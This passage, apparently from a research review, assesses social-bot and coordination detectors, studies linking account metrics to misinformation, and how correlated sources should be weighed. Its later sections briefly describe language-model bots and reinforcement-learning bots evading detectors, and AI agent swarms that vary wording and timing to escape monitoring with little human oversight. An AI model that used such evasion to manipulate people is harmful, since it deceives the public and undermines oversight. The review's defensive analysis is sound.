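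Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in two realistic settings. In one, they repeated a study that had classified 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties as bots in 2017. When they applied the same threshold in 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8 percent. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts, evenly spaced through the list, and concluded that none was a bot.

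More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got a score close to the maximum. One of the flagged accounts belonged to a woman whose only tweet asked Microsoft for help with her account. This is a serious problem for an AI system that reads forums, where people may sign up just to ask or answer one question. New accounts also aren't rare. In Elmas's sample of people and bots who were tweeting, 9.2 percent of accounts were at most 30 days old.

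The other setting was a study of tweets about vaccines, in which Botometer had flagged 197,971 accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of these accounts, 11 of which no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organizations with no sign of automation and the other 5 to be harmless bots, including a feed of research jobs. Deleted accounts may well be bots more often than surviving ones, but even if all 11 had been bots, 88 percent of the flags in the sample would have been wrong.

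Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), a group that includes two of Botometer's developers, replied to this criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They argue that public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, are a poor test of how a detector treats ordinary users. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by the wrong definition of a bot. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking mainly for fake people who manipulate opinion.

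The first objection is reasonable for the tests on Congress and Nobel laureates, but it doesn't apply to the flagged party followers or the accounts that tweeted about vaccines. The objection about definitions is partly valid for the party followers, because Gallwitz and Kreil counted as human a local party office that automatically copied posts from Facebook and Instagram, and six users who had tweeted through game apps. But that objection explains little about the vaccine results, because none of the 116 accounts there showed any kind of automation.

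Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had a similar disagreement with Botometer's developers, who suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged at the 0.76 threshold. Only one had anything that might count as automation, a link that copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

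Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case when they reject Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that these failures discredit the whole field. Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector, which judged accounts one at a time. Other detectors look for groups of accounts that behave alike, a different method with its own errors. Cresci and colleagues also list cases in which platforms removed malicious accounts that researchers had identified.

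Botometer's flags are often wrong, but there is some evidence that its scores are better than guesses. In August 2026, Elmas checked the status of a sample of 5,000 accounts that members of the public had looked up on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. Twitter or X had suspended between 6.5 and 23.3 percent of them, depending on the score, with generally higher rates at higher scores. Suspension is an imperfect check, since platforms also suspend humans and leave many bots alone. Posting rate rose with the score too, though only from 1.07 to 1.31 posts per active day. Elmas had access to only about 1 percent of all tweets, so the real difference could be much larger.

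### Why the benchmarks were too easy

Botometer's published accuracy kept improving while these problems came to light. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, which used Botometer to find bots in discussions of COVID-19, cites an AUC of 0.99 for version 4. Hays and colleagues suggest why detectors that do very well in tests can do very badly elsewhere. They reexamined the public datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors, and found that very simple rules did nearly as well as the most advanced models on most of them.

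One widely used dataset, released in 2017, combines genuine users with several kinds of spam bots and fake followers. A neural network had classified its accounts almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues got 98 percent of them right with a single yes/no question, and they found two different questions that worked. One of them worked because the dataset's creators had taken the genuine users from a project on natural disasters, and all of those users had tweeted the word "earthquake". Fast Company Middle East describes another dataset in which accounts were labeled human if they had ever liked a tweet and bots if they hadn't.

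A detector can learn such accidents of data collection instead of anything general about bots. Models that Hays and colleagues trained on all but one of the datasets did poorly on the one left out. Schutzman, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that researchers often collect data for a narrow purpose and that others then reuse it uncritically for general bot detection.

Cresci and colleagues don't dispute that the datasets have such peculiarities, but they argue that these are unavoidable because one operator often creates a group of bots for a single purpose, which makes the bots resemble each other. Nobody can collect a representative sample of all bots while some operators are still undetected. They also complain that Hays and colleagues presented a familiar problem as new. Botometer's developers had already published a similar test in 2020. Yang and colleagues show its results, in which detectors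 trained on one dataset often did badly on another, sometimes with an AUC below 0.5.

Both sides agree that high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a detector will work on new accounts. Cresci and colleagues call it a misconception that bot detection is "a solved task". They also warn against using features that a dataset's creators may have relied on to select or label accounts, such as Twitter's verified badge, which Katyal's detector uses.

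Yang and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, and Cresci and colleagues all recommend labeling some accounts from the setting being studied. An AI developer who wanted to use account signals on Reddit could have several people independently label a random sample of accounts there, then measure how often the detector misclassified them. This would take work, and the labels could still be wrong. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

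Yang and colleagues also advise against treating every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot, and prefer to compare the distribution of scores across groups of accounts. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether one group is more automated than another, but is less useful to an AI system that has to decide how much weight to give a single post. Such a system could still avoid a sharp cut-off by changing the weight gradually with the score.

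### Language-model bots and other platforms

Most of the evidence so far comes from Twitter accounts that predate capable language models. Katyal says there is no public dataset with hand-checked labels of accounts confirmed to be run by language models, so it is hard to measure how well any detector finds them. Experimental results vary widely. Xiong and colleagues' review of research from 2019 to 2024 cites one study with more than 98 percent detection accuracy and another in which up to 29.6 percent of bots enhanced with language models evaded detection.

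Some researchers expect bots run by language models to be identifiable by their habits. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector designed for such accounts, combines profile data and text with the sequence of an account's actions. It measures how much that sequence can be compressed. A repeated pattern of posts, reposts and replies compresses into a smaller file than an irregular one. This can reveal differences that posting rate misses, since two accounts that both post 30 times a day can have completely different routines.

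But bots can also adapt their behavior. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses bots trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The bots trained against a random forest detector that used follower counts, following counts and posting frequency. Katyal, by contrast, assumed in testing that operators would change only the text of their posts.

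Little of this research covers the sites that AI systems use most. Cresci and colleagues say that researchers concentrated on Twitter because its data were free until 2023, and neglected other platforms. Reddit has since restricted its data too. More than half of the user-generated pages that Zhang and colleagues' research agents retrieved came from Reddit. People there mostly follow topics rather than each other, so an account's friends-to-followers ratio means little. Account data are easier to get from Bluesky and Mastodon, but Cresci and colleagues note that it is still difficult to establish which accounts there are bots.

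## Does suspicious account behavior mean the content is false?

Even a correct bot flag doesn't show that the account's posts are false. A few studies have compared account data directly with the reliability of what people share. The links they found are weak, and some point in opposite directions.

### Account metrics and the reliability of shared news

In *Easy-access online social media metrics are associated with misinformation sharing activity* (2025), a study led from Central European University, Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues examined four numbers that anyone can read or calculate from a Twitter profile. Their 2022 data covered 1.67 million followers of 463 people who had answered a survey about vaccine hesitancy. Only 59,610 of these followers had linked to a site that Media Bias/Fact Check rates. The researchers then removed verified and very popular accounts, accounts that averaged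 more than 32 tweets a day, and suspected bots, leaving 16,586 users.

Each user's factuality score was the average rating of the sites they linked to in up to 500 recent tweets. The researchers compared the lowest-scoring 30 percent of users with the highest-scoring 30 percent.

| Metric | Median, low factuality | Median, high factuality | Effect on chance of low factuality | Effect on chance of high factuality |
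|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,642 | 1,125 | +1.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Tweets per day | 3.26 | 1.94 | +0.23 points | −1.2 points |
| Accounts followed | 2,415 | 1,845 | −1.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Account age in days | 3,242 | 3,578 | −2.2 points | +1.5 points |

The last two columns give the change in percentage points when one metric rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much users typically vary) and the other three stay the same. The effects are small. If one account has a 30 percent chance of being in the low group, an account one standard deviation older has roughly a 28 percent chance. A one standard deviation increase in posting rate raises the chance by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

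Some effects also reverse for part of the sample. Among users who followed many accounts, those who tweeted more were more likely to be in the high-factuality group, and those with older accounts were less likely to be.

Számely and colleagues say their results describe groups and aren't meant to predict what an individual will do, because the groups overlap so much. An AI system that used the results to judge a single post would be making that kind of prediction. The sample also leaves out the accounts that look most suspicious, because the researchers removed suspected bots and hyperactive users. The "low factuality" label is relative. Most users in that group scored below 60 out of 100, which doesn't mean that most of what they shared was false. Older accounts may look better partly because X had already removed some of the worst ones.

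An earlier and much larger study found the opposite for three of the four metrics. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced stories that six fact-checking organizations had judged true, false or mixed. About 3 million people tweeted these stories between 2006 and 2017. The users who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and tweeted less than those who spread true ones. Only account age had the same result in both studies, with newer accounts doing worse.

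The difference in account age was small here too. At any age cut-off, the shares of false-news and true-news spreaders with younger accounts would differ by at most 12.5 percentage points. For comparison, Katyal's detector flagged bots and humans at rates 85 points apart.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree. Vosoughi and colleagues assessed individual stories, but only those that fact-checkers had investigated, and they kept celebrities and news organizations in the sample. Számely and colleagues rated whole sites and kept only ordinary users. A developer who based a rule about posting rate or followers on one of these studies would have it backwards according to the other.

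More recent work doesn't settle the question. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) examined Bluesky in early 2024. Users at the political extremes linked to less reliable sites, and this pattern didn't differ significantly between users with fewer than 10 posts, 10 to 99 posts, and 100 or more. However, only 0.08 percent of posts linked to low-credibility sites, so there was little misinformation to study.

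A small following isn't a reliable warning sign either. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) looked at scientists' posts that linked to either scientific or untrustworthy sources. Scientists with few followers linked almost entirely to scientific sources. The share of scientific links fell gradually among those with more than 10,000 followers.

### Useful bots and unreliable humans

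Many bots exist to pass on accurate information. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017), a review of earlier research, lists bots that post weather, traffic and sports news, and others that fight vandalism on Wikipedia. *Health Misinformation in Social Networks* (2024) mentions bots that published earthquake warnings in Japan. Yang and colleagues also mention bots that share new research papers or deliver health advice to particular groups.

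An account that posts readings from a seismometer is about as accurate as the seismometer. It may also post at all hours, in a fixed format, and follow nobody. A detector could correctly flag it as a bot, and an AI system that then discounted it would lose one of the best sources on a recent earthquake. But not every bot is a useful source, since one that shares every new paper in a field will also share the bad ones.

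Vosoughi and colleagues also tested whether bots were responsible for the spread of false news. They used a bot detector to identify suspected bots and analyzed their data with and without them. The bots sped up true and false stories about equally. False stories spread faster than true ones even when the bots were removed, mainly because humans were more likely to retweet false stories.

Other research from the same year makes bots look worse. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2018) examined accounts that had shared at least one article from a low-credibility site. Botometer classified only 6 percent of them as bots, but those bots posted 31 percent of the tweets linking to such sites, about seven times as many per bot as per human. Of the most active spreaders, 33 percent were bots. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* (2021) describes this as significantly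 more than among the top sharers of fact-checked content. Similarly, in *Credibility of vaccine-related content on Twitter during COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), accounts that spread vaccine misinformation averaged 0.25 on Botometer's score for political bots posing as ordinary citizens, compared with 0.12 for accounts that spread facts.

These results depend on Botometer, which often misclassified people. Even with a better detector, they wouldn't show how often a bot's posts are unreliable, which is the figure an AI system needs. The 2018 study instead measured how many of the accounts that had shared unreliable articles were bots. A platform with thousands of weather bots and a few very busy hoax bots could produce the same figures.

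The people who share the most misinformation may not look automated. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 Twitter users whom they could match to US voter records. In the months around the 2020 election, 2,107 of them, or 0.3 percent, posted 80 percent of the links to fake news sites. At most 7.1 percent of these "supersharers" were bots, which wasn't significantly different from the share among heavy sharers of other political news. Their posting times and the gaps between their posts also looked normal. They differed in their persistent retweeting, which made up three quarters of their tweets.

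Because everyone in the sample matched a real voter, the study would have missed most accounts with invented owners, so it can't show that bots were unimportant on Twitter as a whole. It does show that a detector built to find automation would miss a large amount of misinformation from real people. But discounting everything these people posted would also mean discounting many links to other sites. The average supersharer posted 15.9 links to political news a day, and only 2.8 of them led to fake news sites.

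*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) found that an account's record predicted whether it would spread unreliable material much better than its bot score did. The study ranked 47,012 accounts that had posted low-credibility links in January and February 2020 in several ways, then measured how many retweets each account's low-credibility posts received over the next eight months. The bot score performed worst. Removing the 2,000 accounts with the highest scores from the data left most of the retweets in place. Ranking accounts by how often people had retweeted their earlier low-credibility posts worked far better. The top ten accounts on that list were responsible for 34.3 percent of later retweets, compared with 38.1 percent for the best possible choice of ten.

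This test gives more weight to popular accounts, so a bot that posts only hoaxes gets little weight if nobody retweets it. A bad record also doesn't make every post suspect. Only 3 to 7 percent of the typical superspreader's links went to low-credibility sites, depending on how DeVerna and colleagues selected the group.

Almost all of this evidence, like the evidence on detectors, predates capable language models and X's cuts to its moderation staff. The balance between bots and humans spreading misinformation may also be changing. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) studied accounts that shared cancer misinformation. Most platform measures, such as removing posts or attaching warnings, affected bots for years but may not have deterred humans. If this holds for other topics, humans will produce a larger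 share of the remaining misinformation, and automation will become a weaker sign of falsehood.

### When every account is a bot

On Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, every account belongs to an AI agent, so knowing that an account is automated is useless. The question is instead whether an agent is acting on its own or following its owner's private instructions. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) examined 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days. They argue that a single post can't settle the question, because the owner could have secretly ordered it. A partial exception is a reply that appears so soon after an unexpected event that no human had time to write instructions. Even if a post can't prove either explanation, it could still make one more likely than the other.

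The researchers scored each agent on five signals: reputation points, a verified email address, a link to its owner's outside account, its follower ratio and its ratio of comments to posts. As a group, agents in the top 40 percent averaged 2.71 upvotes, compared with 1.73 for the bottom 40 percent, and took part in twice as many communities. Replacing half of the high-scoring agents with low-scoring ones in the training data for a model that predicts upvotes lowered the model's AUC from 0.640 to 0.586.

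Zerhoudi and colleagues describe these groups as quality tiers, but upvotes measure popularity with other agents, and a well-written falsehood can be popular. The comparison is also partly circular if the reputation points come from upvotes, as they do on Reddit. The study supports using account signals to filter large collections of posts for material that other agents value, but it doesn't show that high-scoring agents are more accurate.

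### Sincerity and competence

Account behavior is only weakly linked to accuracy, partly because signs of manipulation are mainly evidence about whether an author is sincere, meaning willing to say what they believe. An accurate post usually also requires a competent author, meaning one who is likely to believe the truth.

A simple model shows how much sincerity matters. Let s be the probability that a source is honest, and let c be the probability that an honest source is right about the claim. A dishonest source asserts a planted claim whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing the source assert it is sc + (1 − s). If it is false, the chance is s(1 − c) + (1 − s). The likelihood ratio is therefore:

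(sc + 1 − s) / (s(1 − c) + 1 − s)

The table uses c = 0.8 and a claim that seemed 50 percent likely before the source asserted it.

| Probability that the source is honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |

The ratio is at least 1 if honest sources are right at least half the time. In this model, suspicion can therefore justify ignoring a claim, but not believing its opposite. For example, a paid comment praising a restaurant isn't evidence that the food is bad.

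On the hobby forum from earlier, 58 percent of flagged accounts were bots, and we supposed that a third of those bots were deceptive. If everyone else is honest, a flagged account has about an 81 percent chance of being honest, and the likelihood ratio for its claims is 2.4. For a claim that was as likely to be true as false before the account made it, a flag would lower the probability that it is true from about 80 to 70 percent. This change is modest even though the detector was 26 times as likely to flag a bot as a human.

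Incompetence can matter as much as dishonesty. An author who is certainly honest but right only 60 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as a source with c = 0.8 and an even chance of being dishonest. A sincere person repeating a medical myth may have a ten-year-old account and post twice a week, which would give an AI system no sign that the claim is false.

Some sources' claims are evidence for the opposite of what they assert. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models from philosophy. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source is like a coin flip, so its claims carry no information. Olsson and Angere's model allows for "anti-reliable" sources, such as a used-car dealer whose praise for one car suggests that another is better.

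The same thing can happen in the model above if dishonest sources prefer false claims. Suppose they assert a planted claim 90 percent of the time when it is false but only 20 percent of the time when it is true. With s = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. This pattern might be realistic for products too bad to earn genuine praise. But an AI system would need evidence that dishonest sources behave this way, and an account's age or posting rate doesn't provide it. A system that assumed this pattern would also be easy to exploit, since anyone could discredit a true claim by having crude bots repeat it.

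### What account signals add to other evidence

An AI system usually has the text of a claim as well as information about who posted it, and the text can reveal something about the author. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people who read an unexpected claim lowered their opinion of the source's reliability without being asked to connect the two. If someone posts that a single treatment cures every cancer, a system already has good reason to distrust them, and learning that the account is four days old adds little.

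Account signals also matter less when the system can check the claim. Suppose a forum post states the maximum daily dose of a medicine, and the claim seems 50 percent likely beforehand. The system then finds that the official label agrees, which is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The claim is now 99.7 percent likely to be true if the forum user is 95 percent likely to be honest, and 99.3 percent likely if the user is only 50 percent likely to be honest. Confirmation from other users can have a similar effect, but only if they are independent.

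Citations are weaker evidence when an author can choose which studies to cite. A supplement seller might link to one genuine study with a good result and leave out five with bad ones. The system can confirm that the study exists and supports the claim, but the seller's dishonesty still matters because it affected which evidence the system saw. When an account looks suspicious in this way, searching for the missing studies would help more than discounting the one it cited.

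Account signals should be most useful when there is little else to check. If someone writes that a vacuum cleaner's battery failed after 14 months, the post contains no argument or citation, so its value depends almost entirely on whether the author is telling the truth. This advantage is still theoretical, because the studies of account metrics and news sharing didn't test whether the metrics still predict accuracy once someone has read the content and checked its evidence.

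### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Critical thinking textbooks traditionally treat *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the speaker, as fallacies. By this standard, an AI system should ignore whether a post came from a bot, because who makes a claim doesn't affect whether it is true.

But many claims come with no argument to evaluate. Collins and colleagues give the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation without reading the medical literature. The patient has evidence only because doctors tend to be right about treatments. In general, someone's statement supports a claim only to the extent that they would be less likely to make it if it were false, and that depends on the person. Textbooks also list the appeal to authority as a fallacy, so anyone who objects that distrusting bots is a fallacy should also object to trusting a government health site because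 of who runs it.

The objection does hold for arguments that the system can evaluate itself. If a bot posts a mathematical proof and the system can check it, the system has no reason to reject the proof because a bot posted it. The same is true of a quotation that the system can find in the original document.

It also holds when the fact about the source has nothing to do with accuracy. In one experiment by Collins and colleagues, the same advice about treating a cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or "a drug addict". A nurse's training is directly relevant to the advice, but addiction has a much less obvious connection to whether hot drinks help a cough. Similarly, posting 150 times a day is a reason to discount an account's claims only if accounts that post that often are less accurate, and the studies that measured posting rate disagree about whether they are.

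## How is coordination detected, and what does it do to agreement among sources?

A campaign can divide its work among many accounts that each look ordinary, so researchers also compare accounts with each other. These comparisons can expose manipulation and help an AI system estimate how many independent sources support a claim that appears in many posts. That estimate matters even when everyone involved is honest.

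### From shared links to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general procedure that most detection methods follow. The researcher guesses what coordinated accounts would have in common, then chooses a trace, a recorded action that would reveal it. Pacheco and colleagues tried retweets, images, sequences of hashtags, posting times and handles that several accounts had used in turn. Unlike the bot detectors described earlier, the procedure needs no labeled examples.

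Suppose the trace is sharing a link, and four accounts shared these links in one day.

| Account | News story | Shop page 1 | Shop page 2 | A link nobody else shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00 | 10:00 | 16:30 | none |
| B | 13:15 | 10:02 | 16:31 | 20:00 |
| C | 11:40 | none | none | 12:10 |
| D | 18:05 | none | none | 08:30 |

All four shared the news story, but popular stories attract many people who have nothing to do with each other. Rare links are better evidence, so most methods give them more weight. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* uses this formula:

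weight = ln(1 + N/n)

Here N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. The news story gets a weight of 0.69, each shop page 1.10, and a link that only one account shared 1.61. Each account then becomes a list of weights, with a zero for every link it didn't share. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (sum of the products of their weights) / (length of one list × length of the other)

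The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For A and B, the similarity is 2.89 / (1.70 × 2.34), or 0.73. Every other pair scores between 0.12 and 0.16. Without the weighting, C and D would have scored 0.50 just for sharing the same news story.

The last steps are to drop the weak connections and see which accounts remain connected. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B form a cluster and C and D drop out. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of connections in their study of retweets.

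This calculation ignored the times, but many methods count a shared action only if both accounts performed it within a set window. A five-minute window would still connect A and B through the shop pages, but the news story would connect nobody. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested windows from 10 seconds to one day on 14 known campaigns and found that the length of the window determined which patterns they could detect. Short windows suit tightly scripted campaigns. Long windows can catch slower campaigns, but they also connect people who independently came across the same popular post. Some coordination has no common timing at all. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* points out that the copied Chinese posts on X, for example, could repeat the same wording in quite different periods.

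### Similar by chance

Keeping the strongest 0.5 percent of connections always leaves some connected accounts, even if every account acted independently. Very active accounts also tend to look alike because they share many popular items. A *null model* addresses both problems by comparing each pair's similarity with what chance would produce for accounts with the same activity levels, given each item's popularity. This gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would make the two accounts at least that similar.

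The same similarity score can be more or less suspicious depending on how much the accounts post. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, the p-value was below 0.01, so unconnected accounts with the same level of activity would rarely be that similar. For the busier pair, it was above 0.9, so unconnected accounts posting that much would usually be at least as similar.

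Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out when a coordinated group can be found at all. They define signal strength as the average of −ln(p) − 1 over all pairs in the group, which is 0 for independent accounts. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, the best fast test they analyzed needs:

signal strength > √n / (k − 1)

On a forum with 10,000 accounts, this kind of test needs a signal strength of 1 to detect a group of 101, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14. To detect a group of 21, it needs a signal strength of 5, or a p-value of about 0.0025. The test can therefore find small campaigns only if their coordination is much more obvious. This is a problem for AI search, where a few posts can be enough; the marketing firm that Liu and colleagues hired delivered only 13.

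### How well do the methods work?

*A null model* combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links. The best version of its method achieved an average AUC of about 0.75 on nine influence operations, but results varied widely. The AUC was 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

The test also left out most accounts because they had too little activity to compare. About half of the operations' accounts passed the filters, but only 3.5 percent of the ordinary accounts did. For the same reason, an AI system would often have no coordination score for the people whose forum posts it retrieves.

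No single trace works for every campaign. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on 26 influence operations. Counting shared retweets, for instance, failed to detect the Iranian campaigns. The most reliable method on the study's main measure combined four traces and gave less weight to a shared action when the two accounts performed it further apart in time.

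Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä later improved on those results using the same 26 operations. They report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) and recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags) are high. Their best median F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. But both scores relied on the labels. They gave their method the number of labeled accounts to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know, and the earlier score came from whichever cluster best matched the labels.

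Their other results are less encouraging. When they pooled seven traces into one network, the median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on how they modeled chance, so most flagged accounts were ordinary. Nearly every network also contained a group more tightly connected than chance would explain, whether or not that group was the influence operation. An AI developer therefore couldn't treat a tight cluster as proof of a campaign.

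A different approach is to look for the habits of people who work for influence campaigns. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran such campaigns. They described each user's history as a sequence of actions, such as starting a thread, replying to someone or waiting for a reply. The linked accounts posted again within a minute 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary users, but they were more likely to go silent for over three days.

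A classifier trained on these sequences achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two groups) of 94.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for one trained on the text. With only each user's first three actions, the best scores were 91.4 percent for behavior and 74.2 percent for text. These results come from Reddit, which matters more to AI search than Twitter does. The behavior data depended partly on text, because a language model had classified replies as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. The classifier assesses accounts one at a time, so it can't show which of them are working together. Macro-F1 gives both groups equal weight, so it doesn't show how many flags would be correct on Reddit as a whole, where such accounts are rare.

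### Where the labels come from

Almost all of these tests depend on lists of accounts that platforms have removed or publicly linked to a campaign. These lists omit every campaign the platforms missed, and they may make detection look easier than it is. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä got their best results with the simplest models of chance, which leave out people's daily routines and the way popular posts attract attention. They concluded that the known campaigns weren't hiding in ordinary posting patterns, and suggested that accounts that hide better may be missing from the lists.

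The comparison accounts can also skew the results. Researchers chose accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates as the campaigns, and collected at most 100 posts from each on those dates. The campaign accounts had fuller histories, so some of the measured difference between the two groups may come from how the researchers collected the data.

Platforms usually name the accounts they attribute to an operation but don't reveal which ones coordinated with each other, and outsiders often can't check the attributions. Reddit's list named 944 accounts, but 797 had no visible activity when Schneider and colleagues collected their data, and only 99 had enough to study. Their classifier consistently labeled three of the 99 as ordinary users. The posts from those three accounts contained no clear signs of a campaign, so Reddit may have made a mistake or relied on private data such as IP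 addresses.

### Coordination without deception

People have good reasons to act together online. Panayiotou and colleagues mention protests, support for public causes and the spread of emergency information. A union may ask its members to post the same message on the morning of a strike, and fans may share a new song within minutes of its release. During a flood, hundreds of people may repeat a request for boats.

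News syndication can look like coordination even though the readers and editors involved have made no plan. A hundred local papers may print one news agency's report word for word. Pacheco and colleagues give the related example of share buttons on news sites, which generate identical messages for everyone who clicks them.

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate honest from deceptive coordination. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues define deceptive coordination by its intent to deceive other users, but intent rarely shows up in account data. Disclosure and impersonation are easier to check. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that personal AI tools might help people take part in public life if there is clear disclosure and nobody is impersonated. A third test is whether the accounts are inauthentic, meaning they misrepresent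 who or how many people are behind them.

A gun control campaign from 2018 shows how hard these tests are to apply. An app called Backfire Trump tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Pacheco and colleagues found 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags through the app on a single day in October, part of a larger network of 1,175 accounts. Some of the tweets' claims didn't match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a nonprofit that tracks shootings.

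If each account belonged to a real person who had chosen to install the app, nobody was impersonated and the number of supporters was genuine. Disclosure is less clear, because it depends on whether readers could tell that an app had written the tweets. There is no obvious intent to deceive, and the inaccurate claims don't prove it. On balance the campaign looks honest, but an AI system would still be wrong to treat the tweets as 404 confirmations that a shooting had happened, because they all came from one program. If the question were how many people wanted stricter gun laws, however, the same accounts might count as 404 people.

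### Why twenty posts may count as one

Agreement is valuable because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose 20 people estimate how long a vacuum cleaner's battery lasts. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average is more accurate than a typical estimate. If all 20 people copied their estimate from the same page, the average has the same error as the page.

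Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let n be the number of reports, σ² the variance of each report's error (a measure of its typical size), and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two reports, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is then:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent reports has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of reports:

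m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 accounts with a correlation ρ of 0.8, the effective number is 20/16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more accounts hardly raises it, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 accounts | 20 accounts | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages of numbers but only a rough guide for yes/no claims. Suppose each account is right 80 percent of the time, so a single report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Twenty independent reports would have a combined ratio of 4 to the power of 20, or about a trillion. Using the effective number as the exponent gives about 5.5 instead. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that all 20 accounts are repeating one report and a 20 percent chance that they are independent. The correlation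 is again 0.8, but the exact likelihood ratio when all 20 agree is 4.01, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the first report.

This is a reason to count a cluster of coordinated accounts about once, whether or not the members are lying. The union members in the earlier example may all be sincere, but 200 copies of one statement about a factory's safety record are still one statement. If a member describes her own accident, that is new evidence and should count separately.

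Mistakes also do less damage under this rule than under one that treats flagged accounts as dishonest. Suppose five customers independently complain about the same fault, and a detector wrongly groups them. If the claim seemed 50 percent likely beforehand and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct probability is 99.9 percent. Counting the group once gives 80 percent, while ignoring all five reports leaves it at 50 percent.

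The correlation between errors, ρ, is hard to find because it isn't the same as the similarity between accounts. A and B had a similarity of 0.73 because they shared the same links, but that number doesn't measure how often they would be wrong together. Twenty customers may also agree because the battery really is bad, and that agreement shouldn't count against them. None of the detection studies described here measured correlated errors, so a developer would have to estimate ρ from claims whose truth later became known.

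Sources can also be dependent without any sign of coordination. If 20 people read the same mistaken article and mention it over the next year, each in their own words, their accounts may have nothing else in common. Tracing the claim back to the article would reveal more than any amount of account data. Chen and colleagues exploited this weakness with their chain of pages citing each other.

### When AI runs the accounts

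Schroeder and colleagues describe a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They warn that swarms could evade detectors that look for synchrony by varying their wording and posting at irregular times. Much of their paper is a forecast, but *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* cites evidence that AI agents can already reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

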